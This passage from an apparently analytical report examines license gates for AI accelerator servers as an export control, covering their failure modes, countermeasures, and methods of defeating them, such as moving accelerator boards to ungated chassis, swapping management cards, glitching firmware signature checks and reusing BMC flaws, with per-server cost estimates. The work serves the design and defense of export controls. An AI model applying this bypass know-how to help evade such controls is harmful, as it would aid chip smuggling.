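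The authority would also face a rush of requests when it recovered. A million servers that each renew every 3.5 days make about 3.3 requests a second. After an outage of 3.5 days, all one million would be waiting. An authority able to sign ten times its normal load would need more than eight hours to clear them, provided that repeated requests did not slow it down as they did at AWS. The authority should therefore renew the licenses with the least time left first and tell the other servers when to try again.

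All one million licenses would then expire within the same eight hours, unless the authority also spread out the next renewals. Another long outage would stop nearly the whole fleet in one working day instead of over 3.5 days. To prevent this, each gate could set a random time for its next renewal, or the authority could vary the length of the new licenses by a day or two.

Suppose three regulators sign licenses and each is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others. If a license needs two of the three signatures, they can't issue it about 0.03% of the time. If it needs all three, that rises to about 3%. The benefit of the two-signature rule would largely disappear if all three regulators used the same cloud provider.

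### Lost and stolen signing keys

If the authority lost every copy of its private key, lawful servers would stop 6.5 to 10 days later. Chips built to Petrie's 2025 design could not recover, because the matching public key is wired into them.

A gate in the BMC could recover from lost keys, because the manufacturer could release firmware with a new public key and the BMC could install it even after the host had stopped. This works only if the keys that approve firmware are separate from the lost ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could require approval from different parties, so a replacement key could have its own list of approvers.

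Petrie recommends protecting keys from loss and theft with hardware security modules, which sign with a key without revealing it, and with strict control over who can enter the rooms where the modules are kept. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, a thief who stole one key could license only 5% of the machines, and losing a key would put only 5% at risk.

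Theft of the signing key does not stop any server by itself, but withdrawing the key too soon could stop lawful servers, because the gates would reject the licenses their owners had already loaded. The authority should first get a second public key onto the servers, then renew every lawful license with the matching private key, and only then withdraw the stolen key. The thief's licenses would work in the meantime, and could work for even longer on smuggled servers, whose holders have no reason to install the firmware that withdraws the key.

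### Refusing everyone

An authority could also refuse lawful owners by mistake, for example after restoring an ownership database from an old backup. Software often handles a wrong answer worse than no answer. During the October 2025 outage, AWS blocked legitimate users from its support center for almost three hours. The center was designed to bypass a system that checks accounts if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid information instead, so the bypass never took effect.

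A signed refusal of a license would cause the same difficulty, since it is a valid message from a working authority. If the refusal did not cancel the current license, owners would have at least 6.5 days to appeal. The authority could also limit how fast an error spreads. After its outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. An authority could similarly require a senior official's approval before its software refused licenses to more than, say, 100 servers in a day.

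That limit would not stop a government from ordering the official to approve the refusals. If each license required signatures from several countries' regulators, but not from all of them, no single government could withhold every license. Foreign buyers would probably want that assurance before accepting a gate. The requirement would also make an emergency halt harder, because it would apply equally to justified and coerced halts.

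### An attacker who takes over the gates

An attacker could stop servers before their licenses expire. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, that lets an attacker take full control of a BMC without logging in. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

AMI's BMC software runs in millions of devices from at least eleven companies, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia, according to SecurityWeek, but not all of them necessarily had the flaw. SecurityWeek reports that Eclypsium had confirmed affected servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* identifies one of these servers, HPE's Cray XD670, as a model the researchers tested. The US vulnerability database at NIST also lists several NetApp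 products as affected.

Attackers have used the flaw. MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists its exploitation status as "active". The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on June 25, 2025, and gave federal agencies until July 16 to fix it or stop using the products. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

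Eclypsium says an attacker could use the flaw to permanently damage hardware with excessive voltage, alter firmware, or force a server to reboot endlessly. By spreading across a management network, the attacker could do this to thousands of servers, and operators would have to go to the machines to stop it. Eclypsium doesn't report any such attacks, and it sells protection against them. Still, they would require only powers that a BMC already has.

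Many BMCs are poorly secured. At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in products from eight vendors. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that they were largely unpatched, and that some affected BMCs controlled a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware. An attacker could already get into about 12% of the BMCs on runZero customers' internal networks without cracking a password, and the new flaws raised that to about a third. Other operators' networks may be better or worse protected.

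A license gate could slow recovery from an attack that turns servers off, which is already possible without one. An attacker who cut the power could also delete the loaded licenses, and the operator would then need thousands of new ones before restarting. Keeping the licenses and the final decision in the root of trust would prevent this if the BMC had no command to erase the licenses. The authority that issues licenses would also be a new target, because an attacker who controlled it could withhold them from every server without compromising any BMC.

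### Remedies and remaining risks

The times in the table assume a seven-day license, renewal halfway through and a three-day grace period.

| Shared cause | When lawful servers stop | Remedy | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the check | At once, if a date triggers it | Staged firmware release and tests with the clock set forward | A trigger that nobody tested |
| Expired certificate | After 6.5 to 10 days, or at once if the gate keeps rechecking it | A replacement installed well before the published expiry date | A forgotten certificate in a supplier's software |
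| Authority outage | From 6.5 days into the outage | A second signing site and staggered expiry | A longer outage, or one that affects both sites |
| Lost signing keys | After 6.5 to 10 days | Backup keys, and separate keys for each batch | More copies for a thief to steal |
| Mass refusal | After 6.5 to 10 days | Several signers and a daily limit on refusals | Signers who share an error or obey the same order |
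| Attacker in the BMCs | At once | Fast patches, an isolated management network, and licenses kept in the root of trust | A BMC that can still cut the power |

A bug and an attacker are the two causes that can stop many servers at once without warning. A manufacturer should release new firmware slowly in case it contains a bug, but should patch an exploited flaw quickly. CISA's deadline for the AMI flaw allowed three weeks, which is enough time for a manufacturer to update 1% of servers, wait two days, update 10%, wait several more days, and then update the rest. This would catch most faults that appear immediately, but not one triggered by a later date.

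Rollback protection makes a bad patch harder to undo. An operator would normally reinstall the previous version, but the root of trust would reject it if the manufacturer had already raised the minimum version. The manufacturer could wait to raise the minimum until the new firmware had run on many servers for a few weeks. During those weeks, an owner could still reinstall the older version, which has the security flaw.

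## How could the gate be defeated, and on how many servers?

The surest way to defeat a gate in the server is to move the accelerators to a server without one. An owner could also install BMC firmware that lacks the license check, exploit a flaw in the firmware, replace the card that carries the BMC, or supply the missing power or reset signals from another source. The number of servers at risk depends on how much work the method requires per server. A firmware flaw might take months to find, but the owner could then use the same exploit to unlock thousands of servers, whereas a technician moving accelerators has to open every machine.

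### Who controls the BMC's firmware

A license gate has to restrain the party that owns the machine. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, while a mechanism that enforces rules has to treat users as possible attackers. The owner of a gated server has administrator rights and unlimited time alone with the hardware, and is sometimes entitled to write the BMC's firmware.

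That right depends on who holds the signing keys. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* defines owning a device's firmware as having the authority to initialize and update it. By that definition, the buyer of an AI server often does not own its firmware. Supermicro's *Secure Firmware with Cryptographic Signing* says the company signs all firmware for its 12th-generation and later systems, and the server checks the signature during installation. Nvidia seems to hold the keys for its own DGX GB200 and GB300 systems, since its *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* lists one production-signed file for the BMC and another for the HMC, the controller on the accelerator side.

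Other companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips can choose different BMC firmware. AMI (2025) announced that its version had passed Nvidia's tests for two rack-sized systems, the GB200 and GB300 NVL72. If a server used AMI's version, the firmware's signer would probably be AMI or the server's manufacturer.

Some large operators even build and sign their own versions of OpenBMC. In a 2020 exchange on the OpenBMC mailing list, *Secure boot/signed images and GPL code*, developers discussed what this requires of the AST2600, a common BMC chip. If the first owner leaves some of the chip's key storage empty, a later owner can add a new key and retire the old ones. If the first owner fills it, later owners can't supply their own firmware. A license gate would need the key storage to be full, which the developers regarded as a shortcoming.

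The industry is also trying to give owners more control over firmware. The Open Compute Project has published a specification for transferring authority over a device's firmware to its new owner. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, owners can set up their own code signing without permanently burning keys into fuses, so more used hardware can be reused instead of becoming waste. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a root-of-trust chip whose owners can choose their own firmware keys "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer". An owner with that power over the gate could sign firmware that omits the license check, so they would not need to attack the gate.

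The two aims are partly compatible. The Open Compute Project specification allows the owner's approval to be required in addition to the vendor's signature. The operator could similarly sign the BMC's ordinary management software, while a small license-checking program in a separate root of trust accepted updates only from signers chosen by the license authority. Operators would keep most of their freedom, though they would have to accept one component that they could inspect but not change.

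### Attacks that spread as software

An owner without the signing keys needs a file that the server will accept as genuine. Petrie warns that attackers might steal the manufacturer's key, or get an employee to add a hidden weakness or produce a modified version. One such file would work on every server that trusts the key, including smuggled servers whose holders never install an update that revokes the key.

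Attackers can also look for a flaw in the signature check itself, and Supermicro's servers show how hard such a flaw can be to fix. Their BMCs are supposed to reject firmware that Supermicro has not signed. In January 2025, Supermicro disclosed and patched a flaw that let a specially made file pass the check. Ivanov (2026) reports in *Have you patched?* that researchers at his company, the firmware security firm Binarly, found a way around the fix and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro disclosed both problems in September 2025 and patched them, but Binarly got around both patches. Supermicro released a third set of patches in January 2026, and Ivanov reviewed the new code and concluded that it fixed the problem.

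These flaws affected AI servers as well as ordinary ones. Supermicro's two *Vulnerability Disclosure* bulletins, one for the September flaws and one for the later pair, both list the H14DSG-OM, the main board in a server that Supermicro sells with eight Nvidia B300s. The later bulletin lists more than 100 board models. Supermicro says it knows of no malicious use.

The company gave the flaws a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs administrator rights. That requirement hinders a criminal trying to break into somebody else's server, but an owner trying to remove a license check already has those rights, so the usual severity scores would understate the danger to a gate.

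Two weaknesses remained after the third fix. Supermicro was still using the same signing keys, although other checks blocked the older firmware Binarly tried to install. On one of the two boards Ivanov examined, the new checks ran in the BMC's main operating system rather than in a more protected area. He says an attacker with full control of that system might be able to bypass them.

The third fix held, but for a license gate it matters more that many servers had already left the factory with the earlier firmware. Their holders can decline to update. Petrie notes that a single flawed release can remain exploitable indefinitely on any chip whose owner last updated it before the flaw was fixed. Refusing to renew licenses on unpatched servers would get the fix onto lawful ones within one validity period, but it would not affect a smuggled server, which would no longer need licenses once its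 holder had used the flaw to remove the gate.

### Attacks that need work on each server

A person with physical access can replace the hardware that runs the firmware instead of modifying the firmware itself. The DC-SCM standard makes this easier because it is designed to let operators change the card without replacing the main board. For the same reason, Petrie and Aarne consider the card a convenient place to add enforcement. They note that Nvidia's NVL72 uses a slightly smaller card with the same electrical interfaces, so this applies to some of the most powerful AI systems.

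A main board could refuse any card that failed to prove its identity, but in the optional check on Argus, the card authenticates the board instead. Without a check by the board, an attacker could fit an ungated card of the right type. If no such card existed, skilled engineers would have to design one, but a technician could then install each copy in minutes.

An owner who can open the case may be able to supply the missing power or reset signals from another source, though this requires more hands-on skill. The method would depend on the board's design, and a mistake could destroy expensive hardware. A manufacturer can make the attack harder by having the gate control several steps in the startup sequence, but can't rule it out, because the attacker owns the machine that contains the power supplies and wiring.

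Moving the accelerators to another server avoids all of these difficulties. Nvidia sells eight GPUs on one board, called HGX, for other companies to put in their servers. Supermicro's *SuperCluster B300 Front IO* (2025) offers the HGX B300 in one server with Intel processors and another with AMD processors. GIGABYTE's *HGX OAM Server* page lists the B300 and two earlier HGX boards among the options for its servers, also with either make of processor. The board therefore already works with several hosts, and a technician can transfer all eight accelerators at once.

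The new server would need suitable cooling, power and firmware, but it would not need a gate. A smuggler could use an older server built before gates were introduced, or buy one from a manufacturer that never installed them. An empty server contains no restricted accelerators, so it would probably be much easier to export than a full one.

This attack is decisive because the gate controls the server, while most of the value is in the accelerators. Better firmware, a stronger BMC and a card that no one can copy would not help, because they would all stay behind in the discarded chassis. Some newer designs, such as the GB200, are less exposed because the host processors and GPUs share a board, so it would be hard for an attacker to move the GPUs alone. But the attacker could still replace the management card.

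### What a bypass costs per server

The table gives rough judgments for the five classes. Nobody has built a gate of this kind for researchers to attack, so the costs are uncertain.

| Class | Access needed | Skill | Cost per server | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the firmware | Administrator rights and firmware with an accepted signature | Low for an owner with the keys, otherwise a theft or an insider | Almost nothing | As a file, to every server that trusts the key |
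| Exploiting a flaw | Administrator rights | High to find the flaw, low to reuse it | Almost nothing after discovery | As a file, to every server with the flaw |
| Replacing the control module | Physical | High to design a card, low to fit it | One card and a few minutes | As a manufactured part, to compatible boards |
| Supplying the signals | Physical, inside the case | High for each board design | Hours of skilled work | Slowly, with a new method for each design |
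| Moving the accelerators | Physical, plus a compatible server | That of a data-center technician | Another server and hours of work | One server at a time, whatever gate the first server had |

If an attack costs *F* to develop and *c* to apply to each server, the average cost over *N* servers is

*F*/*N* + *c*.

As an invented example, suppose a firmware flaw costs $1 million to find and turn into a reliable file, then $100 a server to use, while moving eight accelerators needs no development but costs $30,500 a server ($30,000 for an empty chassis plus ten hours of labor at $50 an hour). For five servers, the flaw would cost $200,100 each, so moving the accelerators would be much cheaper. For 2,000 servers, the flaw would cost only $600 each. The flaw becomes cheaper at about 33 servers.

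In this example, an owner would never have to pay more than $30,500 a server, because the owner could always move the accelerators. Eight B200s earn about $1,100 a day at the August 2026 rental prices given earlier, so the owner would recover that in about four weeks. Removing every flaw from the BMC's firmware would therefore only delay a large smuggler's profit by those four weeks.

Petrie prioritizes attacks that could be repeated cheaply on thousands of chips over delicate or expensive hardware work. That is reasonable for a gate inside a chip, where tampering may require specialized equipment for each chip. It is less reassuring for a gate in a server, because a technician only has to move a board that Nvidia designed to be installed in other companies' machines.

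AI tools could make flaws cheaper to find. If they reduced the $1 million in the example to $100,000, using a flaw would become the cheaper method at four servers instead of 33, so much smaller groups could use it. Manufacturers could use the same tools to find and fix flaws before releasing firmware. But smuggled servers would still be running old firmware, which attackers can keep searching as the tools improve. The cost of moving accelerators would not change, and it limits how much a gate in the server can achieve even if flaws are expensive to find.

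### A thief, a smuggling network and a state

O'Gara and colleagues, following a report by Aarne and colleagues, classify attackers by how much they will spend and whether they mind being caught. Minimally adversarial attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. Covert attackers spend heavily but still want to hide their activity. Open attackers spend very large sums and do not care who knows.

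The gate would work best against a thief with five servers, who has little money for research and no front company to request licenses. The servers would stop when their licenses ended, and the thief would have to find five compatible chassis or a buyer who had them. The gate would lower the resale price, but the servers might keep some value, since a buyer might want only the accelerators. But if a file that removed the gate were already circulating, the thief could use it without any special skill.

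A smuggling network with thousands of servers can spread the cost of an attack over all of them. Such networks already pay for warehouses, shipping and false paperwork, and in the Liaw case allegedly for replica servers. At ten hours a server, ten technicians could move the accelerators from 2,000 servers in a year. They could start before any license expired, so that the servers could be used as soon as they arrived.

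Such a network also moves from one of these categories to another. While it is buying servers, it has to hide from manufacturers and inspectors. Once the servers are in a country where the license authority has no inspectors, the network can open them without fear of discovery, so countermeasures that rely on catching people would no longer work.

A state can do everything a smuggling network can, and it can also use intelligence agencies to steal signing keys, commission replacement cards, and protect the companies that use them. It could also defeat the gate on a large scale. At ten hours a server, 400 technicians could move the accelerators from 80,000 servers into other chassis in a year. Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate implies roughly that many servers. Finding 80,000 suitable chassis would be harder, but a state with its own electronics industry could have them made.

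A gate in the server would delay a thief, moderately raise a smuggling network's costs, and barely hinder a state. It would affect lawful owners the most, because they are the ones who would leave it in place.

### Testing the countermeasures

An independent root of trust is the most useful defense against altered firmware. According to Ivanov (2025), one of the September flaws also bypassed the root-of-trust feature on Supermicro's BMC. Supermicro lists that feature as part of the AST2600, the same chip that runs the BMC's software. A separate chip with its own firmware would be harder to bypass in this way. But if the root of trust is on a card like Argus, replacing the card removes it. Putting it on the main board would prevent this, but the owner could still take the accelerators.

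If the authority relies on attestation before each renewal, a trusted outside service is a better choice than the BMC for collecting the reports, because an owner who controls the BMC could also control what it sends. An Open Compute Project design allows either one to collect reports from the server's components. Nvidia already provides attestation for all the external roots of trust in its GB200 switch trays, the units that connect the GPUs in a rack.

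Attestation covers only servers that still take part. A server that has escaped the gate needs no license, so its holder has no reason to send anything. The authority would notice that renewals had stopped, but it could not tell whether the server was broken, switched off or running without a gate. Petrie and Aarne suggest having accelerators send a frequent "all OK" signal and investigating any that go silent. That would give inspectors a list of places to visit, but they would still need access to them.

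Random inspections could find missing servers while they are still supposed to be at a lawful site. If a fraction *f* of a site's servers is missing or altered, an inspector who checks *n* at random finds at least one with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At a site with 2,000 servers, checking 60 would give a 95% chance of discovery if 5% were missing, but only 45% if 1% were. Inspectors would also have to recognize fakes. A signed answer from the gate is much harder to counterfeit than a sticker, but it shows only that the gate is there. A front company could send the accelerators to China and keep the original servers, with their gates working and licensed. Inspectors would therefore need signed answers from the accelerators themselves. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia already supports checking such answers at sites with no outside connection.

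An enclosure around the server could make the accelerators harder to reach, and a tamper-evident one would also show that somebody had opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and continuous video from the monitoring of nuclear materials. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing so undetected on a large share of a data center's accelerators would be difficult. The enclosure still depends on an inspector returning to check it, so it would deter a lawful operator but do almost nothing once a server had left the country.

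A tamper-responsive enclosure permanently disables the accelerators when someone opens it, without relying on an inspector. Sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in the walls, detect the opening and trigger the disabling mechanism. Petrie and Aarne describe a mechanism that would apply excessive voltage to critical parts of the chip, and a manufacturer could add it to existing designs. Another would use one-time switches throughout the chip, which would have to be part of the chip's original design. A battery would keep the sensors working during shipment.

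Such enclosures exist for small security devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products, from IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. An AI server is much harder to seal. Each B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so an enclosure around eight would have to let out up to 9.6 kilowatts while keeping tools out. Air cooling needs openings, and Petrie and Aarne propose filling them with metal foam that blocks any straight path to the inside.

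An enclosure around all eight accelerators would be quicker to develop than one around each chip, but a technician could not safely open it when one accelerator failed. The manufacturer could include spares, which would raise the price. False alarms would also be a problem. If they destroyed the accelerators in 1 of every 1,000 servers a year, a cluster of 2,048 servers would lose about two servers' worth a year, or roughly $450,000 at the price in the failed Thai order (about $227,000 a server).

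Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best current enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that a state probably could do it. They find it hard to estimate how much it would cost the attacker to defeat each further device. If opening an enclosure cost $1,000, that would hardly deter someone from smuggling a server that earns $1,100 a day, but a cost of $100,000 might make smuggling unattractive.

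### Pairing the accelerators with the gate

The remaining countermeasure is to link the accelerators to the gate, which they currently have no connection to. Each accelerator could start only after receiving a signed message from the specific gate in its original server. If an owner moved the eight accelerators to another chassis, they would not work. The exchange below is an extrapolation from the license protocols described earlier.

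1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores the gate's public key in protected memory in each accelerator.
2. When an accelerator starts, it creates a nonce and sends it to the gate.
3. If the server has a valid license, the gate signs the nonce together with a time limit.
4. The accelerator checks the signature and runs until the time limit, then asks again.

The time limit prevents an owner from starting the accelerators with a valid license and keeping them powered after it expires. The gate's private key would have to stay in a root of trust that also made the licensing decision. Otherwise an owner could exploit a flaw in the BMC to get the signed message without a license, which would defeat the pairing.

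Pairing would also complicate repairs. If the gate failed, eight healthy accelerators would stop until somebody paired them with a new gate. The manufacturer or the license authority would have to approve each new pairing, which would carry the same risk of false fault reports as replacing a gate. Operators who now exchange accelerator boards between servers would need permission for every exchange.

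To check a signature from the gate, the accelerator needs a protected key, a source of nonces, a way to verify signatures, a timer, rollback protection, and firmware that will not run when the check fails. These are nearly all the features that Petrie's designs require for a chip to check its own license, so the accelerator could just as well verify a signature from the license authority.

The gate would still be useful for keeping the clock and the count of used licenses, but the accelerators' own check would enforce the rules. The accelerators would stay off even if an attacker removed the gate, and no gate in the server could compensate if an attacker defeated that check.

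As a partial solution, a manufacturer could put the check in the HMC on the accelerator board, so that an owner couldn't escape it by moving the whole board to an ungated server. Nvidia already signs the HMC's firmware separately from the BMC's. The owner would still have physical access to the HMC and its connections to the GPUs, so many of the same attacks would be possible on this smaller board. Only a check inside each accelerator would not depend on another component that the owner could replace, and accelerators sold without that check would still start in any compatible server.

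## Would a gate in the chip, the network card or the rack work better?

A gate inside the accelerator would work better than one in the BMC, because an owner could not avoid it by moving the accelerators to another chassis. The quickest way to build one is to add a license check to the accelerator's existing firmware. Dedicated circuits throughout the chip would be much harder to defeat but would take years to arrive. A gate in the network card would mostly restrict large clusters, and a gate in the rack's power equipment would be the easiest to avoid.

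### The case for and against the control card

Petrie and Aarne compare components that could house a "guarantee processor", a small processor that checks whether an accelerator's owner is following agreed rules. One candidate is the DC-SCM, the plug-in card that carries the BMC. They consider it relatively simple to use because the accelerators' performance depends on it less than on other components, and a purpose-built version could easily replace it. The card already has information about the board, such as its power use, and might also be able to read the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model they are working on.

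Manufacturers already treat the card as a replaceable part. Lenovo's *System I/O board replacement* gives instructions for installing and removing it, and Antmicro's *Improvements to DC-SCM 2.1 reference platform* (2026) says customers often want to adapt its design to their own servers.

But easy replacement also helps an evader. Flex (2025) sells cards for any server with a matching connector, so an evader might only have to adapt the firmware of a commercial card to get an ungated one. The NVL72's card is 10% smaller than the standard, which would make the swap harder there.

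Some servers already tie the card to the main board. According to an HPE notice, a technician who replaces either part in certain current models has to bind the two together again. The procedure requires BMC login credentials, which a server's owner would have. To stop the owner from fitting an ungated card, the board would have to require the license authority's approval instead.

Petrie and Aarne object to the card because it is not on the main data path, the route data and instructions take into and out of the accelerator. This would make it easier for an attacker to falsify the readings the card receives.

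### Why an on/off gate can be off the data path

The BMC has a serious weakness for checking workloads. If a rule limited the number of operations in a training run, the BMC would depend on power readings or the accelerator's own count, and the owner could alter either one before it reached the BMC. Reading the accelerator's memory over PCI Express might not help, because Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake the results. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* instead proposes a small chip beneath the HBM that would observe memory traffic directly.

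An on/off gate has to check a signature, measure time and withhold power. It does not need to know what the accelerators are computing. Falsifying workload data would not help the owner, because false data can't produce a valid license. If the license counted powered-on hours, the owner might gain by falsifying the signal that shows whether the host is on, but an expiry date would limit the gain.

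A gate is harder for an owner to do without if it is in a component on the data path, because removing that component cuts the accelerator off from the data it carries. The BMC is outside that path, so an owner who removes it loses only remote management, as long as another source supplies the power and reset signals.

### A check in the accelerator's firmware

Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processor cores that handle tasks such as management and security. A firmware update could add a license check to some of these cores, much as in Petrie's 2024 protocol. The check and the circuits it controlled would be on the same piece of silicon, so an attacker could not easily reach the wires between them.

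Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching as the most common physical attack on this kind of firmware. The attacker installs altered firmware, then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the chip has no protection, the check can wrongly pass. Designers can make this harder by repeating important steps and comparing the results.

A BMC or a root of trust also checks signatures at startup, so it could have the same weakness. But one successful glitch there could release all eight accelerators in a server. If each accelerator had its own check, the attacker would have to repeat the glitch eight times.

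The accelerator's manufacturer would have to sign the update. Nvidia could therefore add the check to its accelerators in every company's servers, while a BMC gate would require work from many server manufacturers. Either update could reach hardware already sold, but only if the owner installed it.

### Thousands of security blocks in each chip

Petrie's September 2025 design would replace the single check in the firmware with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the accelerator.

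Each block separately goes through the nonce exchange described earlier. A controller on the chip collects the nonces and delivers a separate license to each block. The block uses up its allowance as it works and stops when none is left. The controller does not have to be trustworthy, because each block checks its own license.

Each block also performs a small task the chip needs. One might add numbers, and another might send data left or right based on the first digit of its address. If a block stops, the chip's calculations go wrong. An attacker who bypassed only a few blocks would still have an unusable chip. To use it, they would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits that do the useful work.

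The signature-checking circuit accounts for most of a block's size. Compact designs need about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for a whole block. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share taken by 10,000 blocks would be

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

Petrie uses this share of transistors as his estimate of the share of chip area. He acknowledges that fitting thousands of blocks into the chip could complicate its layout, even though they take up little space.

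The main threat he considers is a secret, non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which allows up to $100,000 a chip. In the earlier invented example, moving eight accelerators away from a BMC gate cost $30,500, or about $3,800 each.

An attacker could try to cut and rewire circuits inside a chip with a focused ion beam. Petrie says the most common type of beam is too coarse for the features of current AI chips, and the attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits to each chip. An attacker using voltage glitches would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits, which could run their checks at random times.

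Repeating the block gives much less protection against a design flaw. If every block had the same bug, an attacker who found it could use it on all of them. Petrie therefore recommends several independently designed types of block, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none.

A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knew. Each nonce would select 50 of them for the license to supply. After 100 monthly licenses, an attacker who had kept every answer would know at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. They would have to guess about 25 of the next 50, and trying all 2<sup>25</sup> possibilities at one guess a second would take about a year. An attacker who could restart the block until a nonce selected mostly known bits would need less time.

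The license authority would also have to issue far more licenses under this design. In Petrie's example, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need two licenses per block per day, which is two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. In the earlier example, a million BMC gates would need only about 3.3 licenses a second and would cover eight times as many accelerators.

Faulty blocks could be a problem for lawful owners too. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a disabling defect, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one faulty block. Manufacturers could test for these defects before sale and might be able to switch off the affected part of the chip, but some faults would appear only later.

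### What engineers have built

Petrie reports no prototype of the security blocks, although other engineers have developed compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers.

Work on the related flexible guarantees has gone a little further. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) describe an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne's 2025 study mentions an existing prototype that takes detailed power measurements. Such measurements help check workloads, but they do not test whether a license gate can resist tampering by its owner.

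### How long new chips would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer begins active work. Adding the hardware to all leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, which they call a rough estimate. After the new accelerators launch, the previous generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier, a figure that comes from an analysis by Epoch AI.

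If a manufacturer started in October 2026, displacement would come between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted guarantee hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, when companies would be building many new data centers, but built-in hardware will almost certainly miss that date.

How quickly new accelerators displace old ones depends on how fast companies add them. Petrie and Aarne cite growth in installed Nvidia computing power of about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, the hardware installed when a new generation launched would make up about 11% of total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. Falling to those shares would take about 5.5 and 8 years if growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, or about two and three years if growth rose to three times a year. Manufacturers also keep selling an old generation for a while after the new one launches, which would lengthen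 all these times.

The change from the H100 to Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, will test this estimate. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell around the end of 2024, so the estimate implies that H100s will stop being useful at the frontier between late 2027 and late 2028. It is too early to say whether they will.

In August 2026, almost four years after Nvidia began shipping the H100, it still rented for about half the price of a B200. This is consistent with the estimate, because a chip can earn money long after frontier developers have switched to newer ones. Ungated accelerators could therefore remain worth smuggling for longer than 3.7 to 7.9 years.

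### A gate in the network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a strong candidate for checking workloads because each accelerator in a large cluster exchanges data with other servers through one. Modern cards already have processors and encryption hardware, and a company other than the accelerator's manufacturer could supply a modified card.

Their protocol for forming an encrypted cluster could also serve as a license check. The operator lists which accelerators need to exchange data. Each card requests permission to send data to the machines on its list, and an outside authority returns an approval and those machines' public keys. The card then creates an encryption key for its outgoing data and sends that key securely to the approved cards. A card without approval can't decrypt the data.

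A gate in the network card would leave individual servers usable. GPUs in the same server communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between them, which bypasses the network card. On an H100, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 over the route to the wider network. A smuggler could therefore run a separate AI model on each eight-GPU server and use an ordinary network card to answer users' requests.

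A smuggler who wanted a large cluster could replace all the gated network cards. Amazon fits its own network cards in NVL72 systems. Petrie and Aarne take this as evidence that other suppliers could provide gated cards, but it is equally good evidence that an owner could install ungated ones. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be expensive to change.

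A network gate could disrupt lawful owners less during an outage. Petrie and colleagues suggest that accelerators could always be allowed to return to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum cluster size. Under a similar rule, servers with expired licenses could keep working separately or in small groups. Large training jobs would stop, but many services for users could continue.

### A gate in the rack's power equipment

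In some racks, shared power shelves convert mains electricity for all the servers. A license gate in the shelves' controller could cut power to the whole rack. Oxide wants to use the same service processor in its servers, network switches and power shelf controllers, so engineers might be able to reuse a license check written for one in the others. The rest of this option is extrapolation.

A gate in the rack would do little against smuggling. A common eight-GPU server has its own power supplies, so a smuggler could plug it in outside the rack. Even a server that depended on a power shelf could run on an ungated supply with the right voltage and capacity. A replacement supply would be easier to find than a replacement chassis for the accelerators, because it would not have to match the accelerator board or its firmware.

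### Comparing the five locations

The ratings below are judgments, since nobody has tested a license gate in any of these places.

| Location | Resistance to removal | Time to deploy | Servers already sold | Cooperation needed | What one faulty gate stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Low, because the owner can replace its card or move the accelerators | Months for firmware, longer for board changes | Possible if the owner installs an update | Each server manufacturer or its firmware supplier | One server, usually with eight accelerators |
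| Accelerator firmware | Medium, because the check stays with the accelerator but a flaw or glitch can defeat it | Months for a first version | Possible if the owner installs an update | The accelerator's manufacturer | One accelerator |
| Circuits in the accelerator | High, unless the blocks share a flaw | 1 to 4 years for new designs, 3.7 to 7.9 to displace older chips | Not possible | The accelerator's manufacturer | One accelerator |
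| Network card | Low, because the owner can fit another card | Probably months for firmware and years for a new card | Possible with an update or a new card | The card's manufacturer and large operators | One accelerator's link to the cluster |
| Rack power equipment | Very low, because the owner can use another supply | Probably one to three years | Possible in racks with shared power shelves | Power equipment manufacturers and operators | A whole rack, up to 72 accelerators in an NVL72 |

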